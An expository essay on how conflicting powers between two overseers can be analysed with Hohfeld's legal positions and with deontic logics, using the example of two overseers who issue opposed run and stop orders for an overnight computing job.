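# Conflicting powers among agents that oversee each other

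## Duties, permissions and powers

A conflict of powers arises when two authorities can each decide the same question and no rule settles whose decision counts. Such conflicts occur between courts with overlapping jurisdictions, between branches of government, between pilots and the automatic systems that share their controls, and between programs that supervise other programs. The problem is partly logical, because opposite decisions can leave the same act both permitted and forbidden. It is also a problem of institutional design, because whoever writes the rules can choose who gets which power.

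Suppose a computing centre runs a long simulation overnight, and two overseers, A and B, have authority over the job. An overseer is any person, body or program with authority over the acts or status of another. A looks after the machines and B looks after the research. Under the centre's charter, the set of rules that gives each overseer its powers, either may order the job to run or to stop, and the night operator must carry out every valid order. At two in the morning a cooling unit starts to fail, and A orders the job to stop. B has a deadline at nine and orders it to run. The operator now has a duty to stop the job and a duty to keep it running. B's order permits the job, A's order forbids it, and the charter has no rule for resolving the conflict.

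The fault lies in how the charter distributes powers, since neither overseer has exceeded its authority and the operator has not misread anything. Finding the fault requires distinguishing the operator's duties from the powers that created them, which lawyers have had the tools to do since 1913.

### Hohfeld's eight positions

The American jurist Hohfeld complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. He thought the basic legal relations were too fundamental to define, so he explained them through their connections with one another and through cases, mainly that of a landowner, X, and another man, Y.

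One group of positions concerns what people must and may do. X's claim that Y stay off the land is the same fact as Y's duty to X to stay off. X also has a liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") to walk there, which means only that he owes Y no duty to keep away. Y's matching position is a "no-right", the lack of any claim that X keep away.

The other group concerns changes to such positions. X can end Y's duty to stay off the land by giving him permission to cross it. X therefore has a power, and Y has a liability, which here means that someone else can change his position, for better or worse. Y cannot sell X's land or give anyone permission to cross it, so Y has a disability and X has an immunity. X may not be immune against everyone. For example, a sheriff with a court's writ can sell the land without X's consent.

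Each position has a correlative, which is the same relation described from the other party's side, and an opposite, which is what a party has when it lacks the position.

| Position | In the example | Correlative | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | X's claim that Y stay off | Duty | No-right |
| Duty | Y's duty to stay off | Claim | Liberty |
| Liberty | X's freedom to walk on the land | No-right | Duty |
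| No-right | Y's lack of a claim that X stay off | Liberty | Claim |
| Power | X's authority to let Y cross, or to sell | Liability | Disability |
| Liability | Y's exposure to X's decisions about his duty | Power | Immunity |
| Immunity | X's security against a sale by Y | Disability | Liability |
| Disability | Y's lack of authority to sell | Immunity | Power |

The opposite of a liberty is a duty with the contrary content. If X has contracted with Y to go onto his own land, he has both a liberty to enter and a duty to enter, and there is no tension between them. His liberty excludes only a duty to stay away. The positions also hold between particular parties. Were X to promise Y never to set foot on the land, he would owe that duty to Y and remain free as against everybody else. (Hohfeld made this point with a man who promises one acquaintance not to eat a salad.)

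Under this analysis, some apparent conflicts of rights are not real conflicts. In a case between shipping companies, Lord Bowen saw an apparent conflict between the plaintiffs' right to protection in their trade and the defendants' right to carry on business as they pleased. Hohfeld answered that the first is a claim and the second a liberty, and that the two cannot conflict because one side has the liberty exactly to the extent that the other lacks the claim.

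Two people can hold powers to change the same relation in opposite ways, as in an example from Hohfeld's discussion of contracts. A seller who mails an offer of land gives the buyer a power to close the contract by mailing an acceptance, while the seller keeps a power to end the offer by revoking it. No contradiction follows, because whoever acts first ends the other's power, but the computing centre's charter has no rule of that kind.

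Opposed powers can also coexist for years without trouble. A Virginia statute made certain men "liable to serve as jurors", and Hohfeld read this as a liability to have a duty created, so nobody had to serve until the parties to a case and the court's officers had taken the necessary steps. In the same way, A's power to stop a job creates no duty to stop it until A uses that power. The operator's difficulty came from the charter, but it did not begin until two in the morning.

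Exercising a power can also change other powers. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, observes that an owner who sells a parcel changes his claims, liberties and powers over it, including the power to sell it. This matters when overseers have authority over each other, because a ruling may then remove an overseer's authority to make rulings.

### Obligatory, forbidden, permitted

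Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, gives the first group of positions an exact form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) starts from one operator and defines the others from it, a scheme with European precedents as old as William of Ockham. With x for any statement and ¬ for "not":

- O x: it is obligatory that x.
- F x: it is forbidden that x, defined as O ¬x.
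- P x: it is permitted that x, defined as ¬O ¬x.

Let x be the statement that the job runs. B's order makes x obligatory (O x). A's order makes ¬x obligatory (O ¬x), which is the same as making x forbidden (F x).

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

- K: O(x → y) → (O x → O y)
- D: O x → ¬O ¬x

Standard deontic logic also has a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory, which few logicians defend as more than a convenience. Under axiom K, if the job must leave a log whenever it runs, and it must run, then it must leave a log. The axiom that matters here is D, which the encyclopedia labels "no conflicts". Under D, if the job must run, then it is not also true that it must not run.

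In the usual semantics, each situation has a set of acceptable worlds, which are complete ways for things to go that satisfy every duty in force. A statement is obligatory if it holds in all of them. D requires that this set never be empty. For the operator it is empty, because the job cannot both run and not run in any world. People violate obligations, so O x does not imply x, and D does not predict behaviour. The operator will either run the job before dawn or not, and either way he will breach a duty.

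Giving up D means also giving up the traditional view that every act is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, given the definitions above and the freedom to swap logically equivalent statements, this view holds if and only if D does.

A permission and a prohibition of the same act contradict each other by definition, since P x is ¬O ¬x and F x is O ¬x. Two opposite orders, O x and O ¬x, contradict each other only if we also assume the deontic axiom D.

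Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer and fault the first systems for excluding conflicts between norms from the start. They also report that logicians no longer treat permission as the mere absence of a prohibition. Someone may grant a permission explicitly, and some permissions limit what an authority can forbid later, as a constitutional right does. This last kind closely resembles Hohfeld's immunity. In the case of the two overseers, if B has issued no ruling, the job is permitted only because nobody has forbidden it, so A can forbid it without contradicting anyone. They conflict only if B has explicitly permitted the job or ordered it to run.

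The operator owes one duty to A and the other to B. Whether this removes the conflict depends on how a logic handles the direction of duties. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) applies D to each pair of parties separately, so duties to different parties can clash without a contradiction. In *Normative Positions*, Sergot sets out a proposal by the legal theorist Lars Lindahl under which such duties cannot clash. The proposal treats a duty to someone as a duty whose breach wrongs that person, counts every such wrong as a violation, and assumes that violations are avoidable. The first treatment describes the operator's position better, but it doesn't help him much, because he still has only one job to run or stop.

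### Permission, power and ability

"A can stop the job" might mean that A is permitted to stop it, that an order from A to stop it would be valid, or that A is physically able to stop it. Hohfeld warned against confusing these meanings, using the example of a landowner, X, who has contracted with Y not to sell his land to Z. X still has the legal power to sell the land to Z, and if he does, it becomes Z's. But as against Y, he is not at liberty to sell it. Whether he is physically able to sign the papers is a separate question.

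German lawyers have separate words for the first two, *rechtliches Dürfen* (being legally allowed) and *rechtliches Können* (being legally able). Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, use the pair to criticise an older approach that defined power as a kind of permission. Lindahl had taken one party's power to impose a duty on another as a permission to bring that duty about:

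P(Do_j O(Do_i x))

This reads "j may see to it that i ought to see to it that x". The same idea gives the wrong result for the sale to Z. It implies that X has no power to sell because he is not permitted to, yet the sale takes effect.

Markovich distinguishes permission from power using a test from the logician David Makinson, which looks at what happens when someone acts without one or the other. Someone who acts without permission still performs the act and can expect a sanction, as when a trespasser walks across a field. Someone who acts without power does not perform the act at all, so a man who tries to sell his neighbour's field has not sold it.

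Each of the three can occur without the other two:

- Permission alone: X gives Y leave to cross the land, and a flood then cuts it off. Y may cross and is unable to. Nor would his crossing be an exercise of any authority over the rules.
- Power alone: Sergot repeats Makinson's example of a person with the power to effect a marriage who has neither the permission nor the practical chance to use it. Think of a registrar whose superior has told her to marry nobody this week, and who is ill in bed besides.
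- Ability alone: Y forges X's signature on a deed of sale. His hand is steady enough, but he has no permission to do it and no power to transfer the land.

A parking example from Dong and Roy shows how using a power can create a new duty. Ivy breaches a duty to the city by parking without displaying her permit. She has no duty to pay a fine until an officer with the right power sees the car and issues a ticket.

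These distinctions are easy to lose on a computer, because a single access right may have to represent all three. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) describes eFLINT, a programming language for writing norms that software can check. One explicit aim of its design is to represent power as well as permission and prohibition. The paper also separates physical ability from what the norms permit. Suppose the charter gave B no authority to stop jobs, but B still held an old administrator password. B could halt the simulation, but the operator would be free to restart it, because B had issued no ruling. Suppose instead that A validly orders a stop while the network is down. The job keeps running even though it is now forbidden. Only the conflict between valid rulings puts the charter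 itself in question, so in what follows A and B can carry out whatever they have the authority to decide.

### Two overseers in four versions

Small changes to the charter change the problem a great deal. The four versions below keep the same two overseers and vary only their powers. In each version, the overseers have equal rank and rule at the same time, so neither can gain by ruling first.

Version 1 is the charter from the opening scene, under which A and B may each order the operator to run or stop a single job. In Hohfeld's terms, each overseer has two powers over the operator, one to impose a duty to run the job and one to impose a duty to stop it. The operator has the matching liabilities and no immunity against either overseer.

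In version 2 the job runs by default, and each overseer may only stop it. An overseer that wants the job to run can only withhold its own stop order and hope that the other does the same. Each therefore has a veto but no power to make the job run.

Version 3 drops the job and has the overseers oversee each other. A decides whether B is on or off, B decides whether A is on or off, and neither decides its own status. Four results are conceivable: both on, only A on, only B on, or both off. Each overseer has a power over the other, a liability to the other, and a disability regarding its own status. An overseer that is off cannot issue valid rulings, so each decides whether the other keeps its powers. They rule simultaneously, so neither loses its power before using it.

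Version 4 is the same except that each overseer may also restore itself. In version 3 only B decided A's status, but now A decides it too, so B may rule that A is off while A rules that A is on. The same conflict can arise over B's status. The power to restore itself does not give A an immunity, because B still has the power to switch A off.

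## When two powers conflict

Version 1, with its single job and two overseers of equal rank, is enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose that on a later night the machines are healthy and A permits the job to run, while B, who has found an error in the input data, forbids it. Both rulings reach the operator at two o'clock. With x again standing for the statement that the job runs, the argument has five premises:

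1. To be permitted is not to be forbidden, so P x amounts to ¬F x.
2. Both powers reach the same act, x.
3. Both rulings are valid, since each overseer had the authority to rule and followed the charter's procedure.
4. Neither ruling outranks the other.
5. Both rulings are in force at the same time.

The derivation also uses the meaning of "power". An overseer with a power over an act can change the act's status by a valid ruling. The act keeps its new status while the ruling is in force, unless a superior ruling displaces it.

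| Line | Statement | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A has ruled that x is permitted, and B has ruled that x is forbidden | What happened at two o'clock |
| 2 | P x | Line 1, premises 2 to 5 |
| 3 | F x | Line 1, premises 2 to 5 |
| 4 | ¬F x | Line 2, premise 1 |
| 5 | F x and ¬F x | Lines 3 and 4 |

The charter in version 1 provides for orders rather than mere permissions. But under axiom D, an order to run implies permission to run, which is enough for the argument.

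Line 4 uses only half of premise 1, the step from "permitted" to "not forbidden". A logic of explicit permissions can keep that half. For example, *Casting the Light of the Theory of Opposition* (de Oliveira Lima, Griffo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a liberty that a legal system grants from a gap in its rules. The granted liberty still implies that there is no duty to the contrary, so the contradiction still follows. To avoid the contradiction at this step, a logic must let the same act be both explicitly permitted and forbidden, and some logics do.

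Premise 2 needs a strict reading too. In Dong and Roy's logic, as in others that specify to whom each duty is owed, a freedom held only against A does not contradict a duty owed only to B. So let every duty under the charter be owed to the computing centre, which employs him.

Removing any one premise leaves the other four consistent. Without premise 1, the log for the night has one entry for a permission and one for a prohibition, and neither entry negates the other. If the powers cover different acts, A may have permitted the use of the machines and B forbidden the use of the data, and the operator can run something else. If B's order lacked a signature that the charter requires, it was void and x was never forbidden. If the charter puts prohibitions above permissions, B's ruling overrides A's. And if each new ruling ends the one before it, only the later ruling is in force.

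Any solution must therefore reject at least one premise, and rejecting one is enough. Premise 1 is about the logic of permission, while the charter's author controls the other four. It isn't always obvious which premise a rule rejects. For example, "the later order prevails" could be a rule about rank, which would reject premise 4, or a rule about when orders lapse, which would reject premise 5.

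Some jurists would reject premise 3 for every case of this kind, because they hold that valid legal rules cannot conflict. Munzer, in *Validity and Legal Conflicts*, thought that this doctrine had not been examined directly. Some of its defenders believe that a conflict between valid rules would be a logical contradiction, and others seem to assume that a valid rule settles conclusively what someone must do. Even if they are right, the doctrine won't help the operator much, because it implies only that at least one of his two orders is void. He needs to know which one, and the charter needs a further rule to settle that.

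### Four kinds of clash

The contradiction between A's permission and B's prohibition is only one of several things that people call a conflict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a dilemma as a situation in which someone must do each of two acts and can do either, but cannot do both. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind and wants it back. Many readers find that case too easy, since protecting people from harm matters more than returning a loan. The operator in the opening scene has one order to run the job and another to stop it, with no such ranking to decide between them.

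A duty can also contradict a liberty to do the opposite. In *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, Kramer gives the example of Mary, who owes John a duty to pay him £100. The statement that she has this duty negates the statement that she is at liberty, as against John, not to pay, so exactly one of them is true. A's permission and B's prohibition contradict each other in this way, because together they give the operator a liberty to run the job and a duty not to.

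The same can happen among Hohfeld's other four positions. Suppose clause 4 of a charter gives A the power to stop any job, and clause 9 makes B's jobs immune from every other overseer. Read literally, the charter makes B both liable to A's rulings and immune from them, so it contradicts itself even before anyone makes a ruling. Lawyers usually avoid the problem by reading the power as limited. De Oliveira Lima and colleagues call this a "qualified competence" and use taxation as an example. A state may tax property in general, but an embassy may be immune, in which case an attempt to tax it has no legal effect.

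Removing all immunities from the charter would prevent this kind of clash, but Kramer argues that other rights depend on some of them. Suppose Melanie has a claim that Luke not punch her, but Luke can cancel it by swinging his fist at her face. Then she has no such claim, because the act that would breach it also abolishes it. For the same reason, an overseer's permission would be worthless if it lapsed as soon as the operator started the job.

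Finally, two powers may clash only when both overseers use them. This was the case in version 1 before two o'clock. A could have permitted a hundred jobs and B could have forbidden a hundred others without conflict. A lawyer who compared the charter's clauses in pairs would catch the clash between clauses 4 and 9 but could easily miss this one, since no clause contradicts another. To find it, she would have to check every combination of rulings that the charter allows.

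### Conflict and contradiction

Kramer's distinction between conflict and contradiction depends on rejecting axiom D. Without that axiom, two opposed orders do not contradict each other. Kramer holds that a person can bear two opposed duties at once, and calls such duties "far from inconceivable" (quoted by de Oliveira Lima and colleagues). On his view, someone with a duty to run the job and a duty to stop it is in an unhappy position, but one that can be described consistently. A duty to stop the job and a liberty to run it do contradict each other, so nobody can have both.

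Under this distinction, Kramer can accept that both duties exist if A orders the job to run and B forbids it. If A merely permits the job and B forbids it, Kramer cannot accept that both the permission and the prohibition hold, even though A has asked for less. In practice, opposed orders are harder for the operator, because he must disobey one of them. If he receives a permission and a prohibition, he can stop the job and breach nothing. But this gives the prohibition priority, so A's power to permit has no effect whenever B objects.

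Philosophers disagree about whether opposed duties are possible. De Oliveira Lima and colleagues contrast Kramer with the legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore, since Hurd and Moore accept standard deontic logic in full and rule out conflicting obligations. In *Friendly Combat Over Moral Combat* (2020), Hurd defends the view that the best moral theory would not give people rights or duties to perform acts that thwart one another. A familiar argument against opposed duties is that if the operator must run the job and must not run it, then he must do both. But nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so at least one of the duties was never real. A defender of opposed duties can refuse to combine them, because A and B each ordered something possible and nobody ordered both.

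According to Philosophy Now's *When Worlds moral and causal Collide*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives up part of traditional deontic logic to allow for conflicts of duty, while Earl Conee keeps the logic and denies that such conflicts exist. The article argues from experience against Conee. A person who misses dinner with a friend because of a more urgent duty still owes the friend an explanation and an apology, which would be strange if the duty to turn up had vanished.

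On Timmermann's (2013) reading of Kant in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, duties never conflict, but "grounds" of obligation can. These grounds are real reasons that aren't enough to settle what to do. The defeated ground can explain the regret and the apology without a second duty, so the apology doesn't settle whether duties can conflict, at least in morality.

Kramer's position looks stronger for a charter. Hurd's claim is about the best moral theory, but people who draft charters are often tired or working from an old template. If the centre disciplines an operator for disobeying either order, it treats both as binding, whatever a better set of rules would have required. The Kantian treatment could still work for a charter, but only with some way to turn two competing grounds into a single verdict. Premise 4 excludes the most obvious way, which is to rank the rulings.

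### Rulings as updates

The five-premise argument describes the whole night at once, while Dong and Roy's logic models each ruling in turn. In their logic, a model of the norms contains a set of possible situations and, for each pair of parties, a ranking of those situations by how well they accord with one party's duties to the other. In simple cases, a duty holds if all the top-ranked situations satisfy it. Using a power updates the model. The update specifies when the overseer can use the power, which legal facts become true or false, and a new ranking. The new ranking takes priority, and the old one only breaks ties.

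Take a model with two situations, one in which the job runs and one in which it stops. At first they rank equally, and the operator has no duty either way. B's order to stop puts the second situation on top, so he must stop the job. If A then orders the job to run, the ranking reverses and he must run it. If A had ruled before B, he would have ended the night with a duty to stop. (A ruling from A that merely ranked the two situations equally would leave B's prohibition in place, because the old ranking would then decide.)

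Each ruling leaves a consistent state, because an update always produces exactly one model, and in a model every statement is either true or false in a given situation. The form of the rankings also guarantees that one party's unconditional duties to another never conflict. In this logic, the job is never both obligatory and forbidden, no matter how many orders A and B issue or in what sequence.

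Dong and Roy's own example continues the story of Ivy's parking fine. After John, the parking officer, has issued the ticket, Mary, his superior at the town hall, cancels his decision, and the fine goes away. They work through only this sequence, but their definitions also settle the reverse. If Mary acts first, there is no fine to cancel, and John's ticket then creates one. Mary's seniority makes no difference, since the name attached to an update plays no part in the mathematics. (Dong and Roy add that Mary's ruling restores the original model exactly. By their definitions it removes the fine but does not restore the ranking that John's ruling removed. The point about sequence survives this.)

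This reversibility improves on Markovich's treatment of powers, which uses public announcements. An announcement permanently deletes situations from the model, so a later ruling cannot bring them back. Modeling a charter that lets one overseer stop something and another restore it requires updates that later updates can undo.

The logic avoids the contradiction by taking rulings one at a time, so that the last one prevails, which amounts to rejecting premise 5. It does not cover two rulings made at the same instant, because it has no operation for applying two updates together. Pooling the two rankings would not help. One ranks running the job above stopping it and the other does the reverse, so the combined ranking makes them equal and the operator is free to do either. The result is consistent, but neither valid order has taken effect. If the centre's computer instead processed the orders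 in the sequence they arrived, a few milliseconds of network delay could decide whether the job was lawful.

### Holding opposed powers without using them

Under Hohfeld's scheme, the charter is consistent at midnight, before either overseer has ruled, because B's power to forbid the job is not the opposite of A's power to permit it. The newer logics give conflicting results, mainly because they define "power" differently.

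Dong and Roy offer two definitions. Under the global definition, someone has a power regarding a legal position if some act available to them would result in that position. An agent can therefore have both a power to create a duty and a power to remove it. The drawback is that acts that change nothing also count. John would have a power regarding Ivy's duty to display her permit merely because the duty remains after his rulings. The local definition requires the act to change the position, so a power to create a position exists only where the position is absent, and a power to cancel it only where it is present. Opposed powers therefore cannot exist at the same time, because the position would have to be both present and absent before the act.

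The same reasoning applies to A and B. If the job is permitted at midnight, B has a local power to forbid it, and A has no local power to permit it until B forbids it. People who write charters need not worry about this inconsistency, which arises because the local definition ties "power" to the state of the norms at one moment. A's authority under the charter is the same before and after B's ruling, so the global definition is the better guide to what a charter gives its overseers.

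*Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, by Dong, van der Torre and Yu, treats conflicts between powers as a design problem. It studies agreements in which a missed duty gives someone the power to claim a remedy, and it adds constraints to prevent conflicts. One constraint forbids making two remedial powers available in the same case if they would create incompatible claims. Another allows a power to revise the agreement to exist alongside an incompatible power, but using either one disables the other.

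In their example, a municipality pays a park contractor late. The contractor can declare a breach and claim compensation, or the two parties can agree to extend the deadline by 30 days. After an extension, the contractor can no longer declare that breach, and after a declaration, nobody can revise the deadline for that case. This arrangement is safe partly because the contractor must consent to an extension, and so takes part in both acts and is unlikely to do both at once. A and B, however, rule independently. Having the first ruling disable the other overseer's power would resolve the conflict on most nights, but not on a night when they rule at the same moment.

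Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, give an account of powers that does include simultaneous choices. STIT stands for "seeing to it that". An agent sees to it that something is so if the agent's choice guarantees it, whatever everyone else chooses. Time moves in steps. What each agent ought to do at the present step is fixed, and a choice made now can change duties only from the next step on. Rong and Ding approximate agent a's power to bring about φ as

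◇[a]X φ

where ◇ means "it is possible that", [a] means "a sees to it that" and X means "at the next step". If A and B had opposed powers of this form over the job, both of these would be true:

- ◇[A]X ¬F x
- ◇[B]X F x

Rong and Ding's assumptions exclude such a pair, though they do not discuss it. As is usual in STIT logics, any choice open to one agent can occur together with any choice open to another. A and B could therefore both make the choices in question, and at the next step the job would be both forbidden and not forbidden. That is a contradiction, so the two formulas cannot both be true, even if neither overseer ever uses its power. The logic also rules out the operator's two opposed orders, because it assumes that every agent always has at least one allowed act.

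The result depends on treating a power as a guarantee. In version 1, A can ensure that the job is permitted only if B does not forbid it, and B's power has a matching limit. Rong and Ding also suggest a weaker formula, closer to legal power, in which a certain act always has a certain legal effect at the next step. Under this formula, A and B can hold opposed powers without contradiction, but only if they can never use them at the same step. The centre could arrange this with a terminal that accepts an order from only one overseer at a time.

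## Logics that allow contradictory rulings

The first premise of the five-premise argument equates "permitted" with "not forbidden". Someone who rejects that premise can leave the charter as it is. A's permission and B's prohibition may then both be valid, with equal rank and force, so reasoning about them requires a logic that can handle the conflict. Standard deontic logic can't, and it fails in a different way on each of the two nights that went badly for the operator.

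### How one conflict spreads

On the night of the data error, A permitted the job, x, and B forbade it. By the standard definitions, B's ruling, F x, means O ¬x, and A's means ¬O ¬x. In classical logic, anything follows from such a pair. For example, let y be the statement that the operator must wipe the disks. F x is true by B's ruling, so "F x or y" is also true. But F x is false by A's ruling, so y must be true. These steps use no axiom about obligation, so dropping axiom D would not block them.

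On the night of the cooling failure both overseers gave orders, and here dropping D helps a little, because O x and O ¬x no longer contradict each other. But Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, in *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, include a survey by the logician Lou Goble, who shows that everything then becomes obligatory:

1. O x and O ¬x. These are the two orders.
2. O(x ∧ ¬x), by aggregation: if each of two things is obligatory, so is the combination.
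3. (x ∧ ¬x) → z, for any statement z, because a contradiction implies everything.
4. O z, by inheritance: whatever follows from something obligatory is obligatory too.

So the operator must wipe the disks, and the same steps imply that he must also leave them alone. The semantics gives the same result, because no world is acceptable and every statement holds in all members of an empty set. Logicians call this deontic explosion. It is less severe than the collapse on the other night, since statements about the machines themselves can still be true or false, but it makes every act a duty and so gives the operator no guidance.

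### Rulings and statements about rulings

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose work in the early 1950s launched modern deontic logic, late in life came to believe that norms cannot contradict each other. "Stop the job" is neither true nor false, so it can't be the negation of anything. The statement that B has forbidden the job, however, can be true or false. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, whom Jörg Hansen quotes in another chapter of Gabbay and colleagues, held that the logic of norms merely reflects the logic of such statements.

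On this view the first line of the derivation is harmless, because "A has permitted the job" and "B has forbidden the job" are both true entries in the night's log. The next two lines cause the problem by turning these entries into claims about the status of the job itself. To make those claims compatible, a logic needs a kind of permission that is more than the absence of a prohibition.

*Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, by Olszewski, Parent and Van der Torre, defines weak and strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if the norms in force do not forbid it. It is strongly permitted if it follows from the obligations in force together with a permission that someone has issued.

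Whether a permission is strong or weak can decide what else a person must do. Governatori and Mullins illustrate this in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* with three tax rules. The first says that anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year owes Italian tax on their worldwide income. The second exempts certain citizens of countries that have a tax treaty with Italy. The third says that anyone exempt for some other reason who chooses not to pay in Italy must declare where they do pay. The second rule gives the treaty citizens a strong permission not to pay, and they need not declare anything. A visitor who stays for a hundred days has only a weak permission, because neither of the first two rules applies to him. If he chooses not to pay in Italy, he must declare where he does pay.

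On the night of the data error, the job is strongly permitted because A issued a permission. It is also forbidden because B issued a prohibition, so it is not weakly permitted.

Distinguishing weak from strong permission isn't enough to avoid the contradiction, since Governatori and Mullins draw this distinction and still assume that no act is both forbidden and permitted, whether weakly or strongly. A logic must also block the inference from "strongly permitted" to "not forbidden".

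That refusal may be reasonable, or it may just define the problem away. Sven Ove Hansson's chapter in Gabbay and colleagues gives some reason to think that legal codes already work like this. Someone who believes that La Paz is the capital of Bolivia, and then accepts that it is Sucre, gives up the old belief at once. But a parliament may add a right not to suffer discrimination without changing an older law that lets employers hire and fire as they please. Both stay in the code, and courts deal with the conflict case by case.

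Keeping both rulings helps when someone later withdraws one. Hansson imagines a school that requires four hours of schoolwork every day. If the headmaster orders pupils outdoors on Sundays as an exception, and the school board later revokes that order, schoolwork is required on Sundays again. If the board had rewritten the original rule to leave out Sundays, revoking the outdoor order would not restore the Sunday schoolwork. Similarly, if B discovers that the data were fine after all and withdraws the prohibition, A's permission is still in the log, so A does not have to grant it again.

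### Labelling each ruling with its source

A quicker repair is to label each operator with the overseer's name. A permits the job, written P_A x, and B forbids it, written F_B x. P_A x means that A has not forbidden the job, and F_B x means that B has, so both can be true. Each overseer's rulings can still obey all of standard deontic logic, and a contradiction arises only if a single overseer contradicts itself.

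Goble objects to this with an example from the philosopher John Horty. The law of Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or do alternative national service. His conscience forbids him to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to do the alternative service, but nobody can draw that conclusion with labelled operators, because neither the law nor his conscience requires that service in particular.

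The operator could easily face the same difficulty. Suppose A orders him to stop the job or move it to the spare machines, and B orders him not to stop it. He can obey both by moving the job, and he obviously should. But neither A nor B ordered the move, so to conclude that he ought to make it, he needs an "ought" without a label that combines duties from both overseers. On the night of the cooling failure, that "ought" again yields both O x and O ¬x.

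The charter in version 1 already contains the common "ought", since it requires the operator to carry out every valid order, whoever gave it. A logic that leaves this "ought" out therefore omits part of the charter. Labels are a good way to record who ruled what, but they don't resolve the conflict, because it isn't a dispute about who made each ruling.

Labels also don't help when a single overseer makes two incompatible demands. Goble cites Ruth Barcan Marcus's case of twins in mortal danger, where a rescuer can save either one but not both. Both duties come from the same principle, so labeling them by source doesn't distinguish them.

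### Weaker rules of inference

The remaining repair is to block the four-line derivation of explosion. Some logicians reject line 3 and adopt a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. More often, logicians drop or restrict aggregation or inheritance.

Without aggregation, the duty to run the job and the duty to stop it both hold, but they don't combine into a duty to do both. One way to model this is to give each overseer its own standard of acceptable worlds and count a statement as obligatory if it holds in all the acceptable worlds of at least one standard. The argument about Smith needs aggregation too, so its conclusion can't be derived in this logic either.

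The natural compromise is to combine duties only when a person can fulfil them together. This handles the Smith case, but Goble shows that it also indirectly brings back the explosion. Let z be anything possible, such as wiping the disks.

| Line | Statement | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O x and O ¬x | The two orders |
| 2 | O(x ∨ z) and O(¬x ∨ z) | Inheritance |
| 3 | O((x ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ z)) | Aggregation, allowed because doing z fulfils both |
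| 4 | O z | Line 3 is logically equivalent |

Goble's own systems therefore restrict inheritance, at line 2. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, state the restricted rule as follows:

If x → y is a theorem, then so is P x → (O x → O y).

Here P x means, as before, that there is no duty to the contrary. The consequences of an obligation are themselves obligatory only if no duty opposes that obligation. When both orders are in force, running and stopping are each opposed, so line 2 fails. Strasser and colleagues prove that these systems block four forms of explosion, including a mild one that makes every act either obligatory or forbidden.

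The drawback of these systems is that they block ordinary inferences even when there is no conflict. If B orders the operator to run the job and keep a log, it doesn't follow that he must keep a log. Someone first has to add by hand the assumption that nothing opposes running the job and logging it. With a long list of orders, most of the effort goes into finding out which of these assumptions are safe to add, and a wrong one produces a contradiction.

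Strasser and colleagues therefore build "adaptive" versions, which treat every obligation as unopposed unless the premises show otherwise. When orders don't conflict, these systems give the same results as standard deontic logic. When two duties are incompatible, the systems yield a duty to fulfil one or the other. This is sensible for Marcus's rescuer, who may not go home and leave both twins to die. But the operator gets only a duty to run the job or not run it, which he fulfils whatever he does.

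These logics have a larger gap in how they treat permission. Goble and Strasser and colleagues all define it as the absence of a contrary obligation, so A's permission and B's prohibition still contradict each other in their systems. Robaldo and Pozzato (2024) observe in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* that most conflict-tolerant logics focus on clashes between obligations and leave out this case. Weaker rules help with the five-premise argument only when combined with explicit permissions.

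### Keeping the norms outside the logic

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre devised around 2000, allows that combination. It stores each norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that if a is the case then x ought to be. The pairs are neither true nor false. A user feeds in the facts, and a procedure returns the obligations. The simplest procedure derives everything that follows from the facts, selects the norms whose conditions are among the results, and returns everything that follows from those norms' conclusions. If the conclusions include both "run" and "stop", the last step makes everything obligatory, as before.

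The constrained form of the logic avoids this by never using all the norms at once. It looks for maximal consistent subsets, which are sets of norms that give a consistent output and would stop doing so if they included any more of the norms. Suppose A has ordered the operator to stop the job and, separately, to save the log, while B has ordered him to run it and to email the research group. There are two such subsets:

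- stop, save the log, email the group
- run, save the log, email the group

A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every subset, so it concludes that the operator must save the log and send the email, but has no settled duty about the job. A bold reasoner accepts whatever follows from at least one subset, so it accepts both opposed duties about the job.

The cautious result is useful because the conflict stays limited to the point where A and B disagree. Goble's systems also limit it in this example, because the premises already include the duties to save the log and to send the email.

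Both approaches do worse when an overseer combines several demands in one order. Goble considers a man with one duty to pay his taxes and register for service, and another to withhold his taxes and volunteer with the homeless. It seems he should at least register and volunteer, but Goble concedes that his restricted inheritance rule does not yield both duties.

The cautious method has a similar problem. If A had issued "stop the job and save the log" as a single norm, and B had issued "run the job and email the group", each subset would contain just one norm. For the uncontested part, the method would then yield only a duty to save the log or email the group. A centre that uses either method should ask for one instruction per order.

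Other versions check consistency at each step of the derivation. Olszewski and colleagues survey sixteen input/output logics, half of which have such a check. Those with the check that also allow unlimited inheritance still explode, by the same derivation through x ∨ z. The rest lack inheritance so, again, an order to run the job and log it does not imply an order to log it.

### Testing permissions against obligations

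Olszewski and colleagues also generalise a test, called cross-coherence, for sets of norms that mix permissions with obligations. It asks whether there is any consistent set of circumstances in which

- the obligations yield some result u,
- the obligations together with one explicit permission yield some result v, and
- u and v cannot both be true.

If there is, the set fails. It fails immediately on the night of the data error, where u is "the job does not run" and v is "the job runs".

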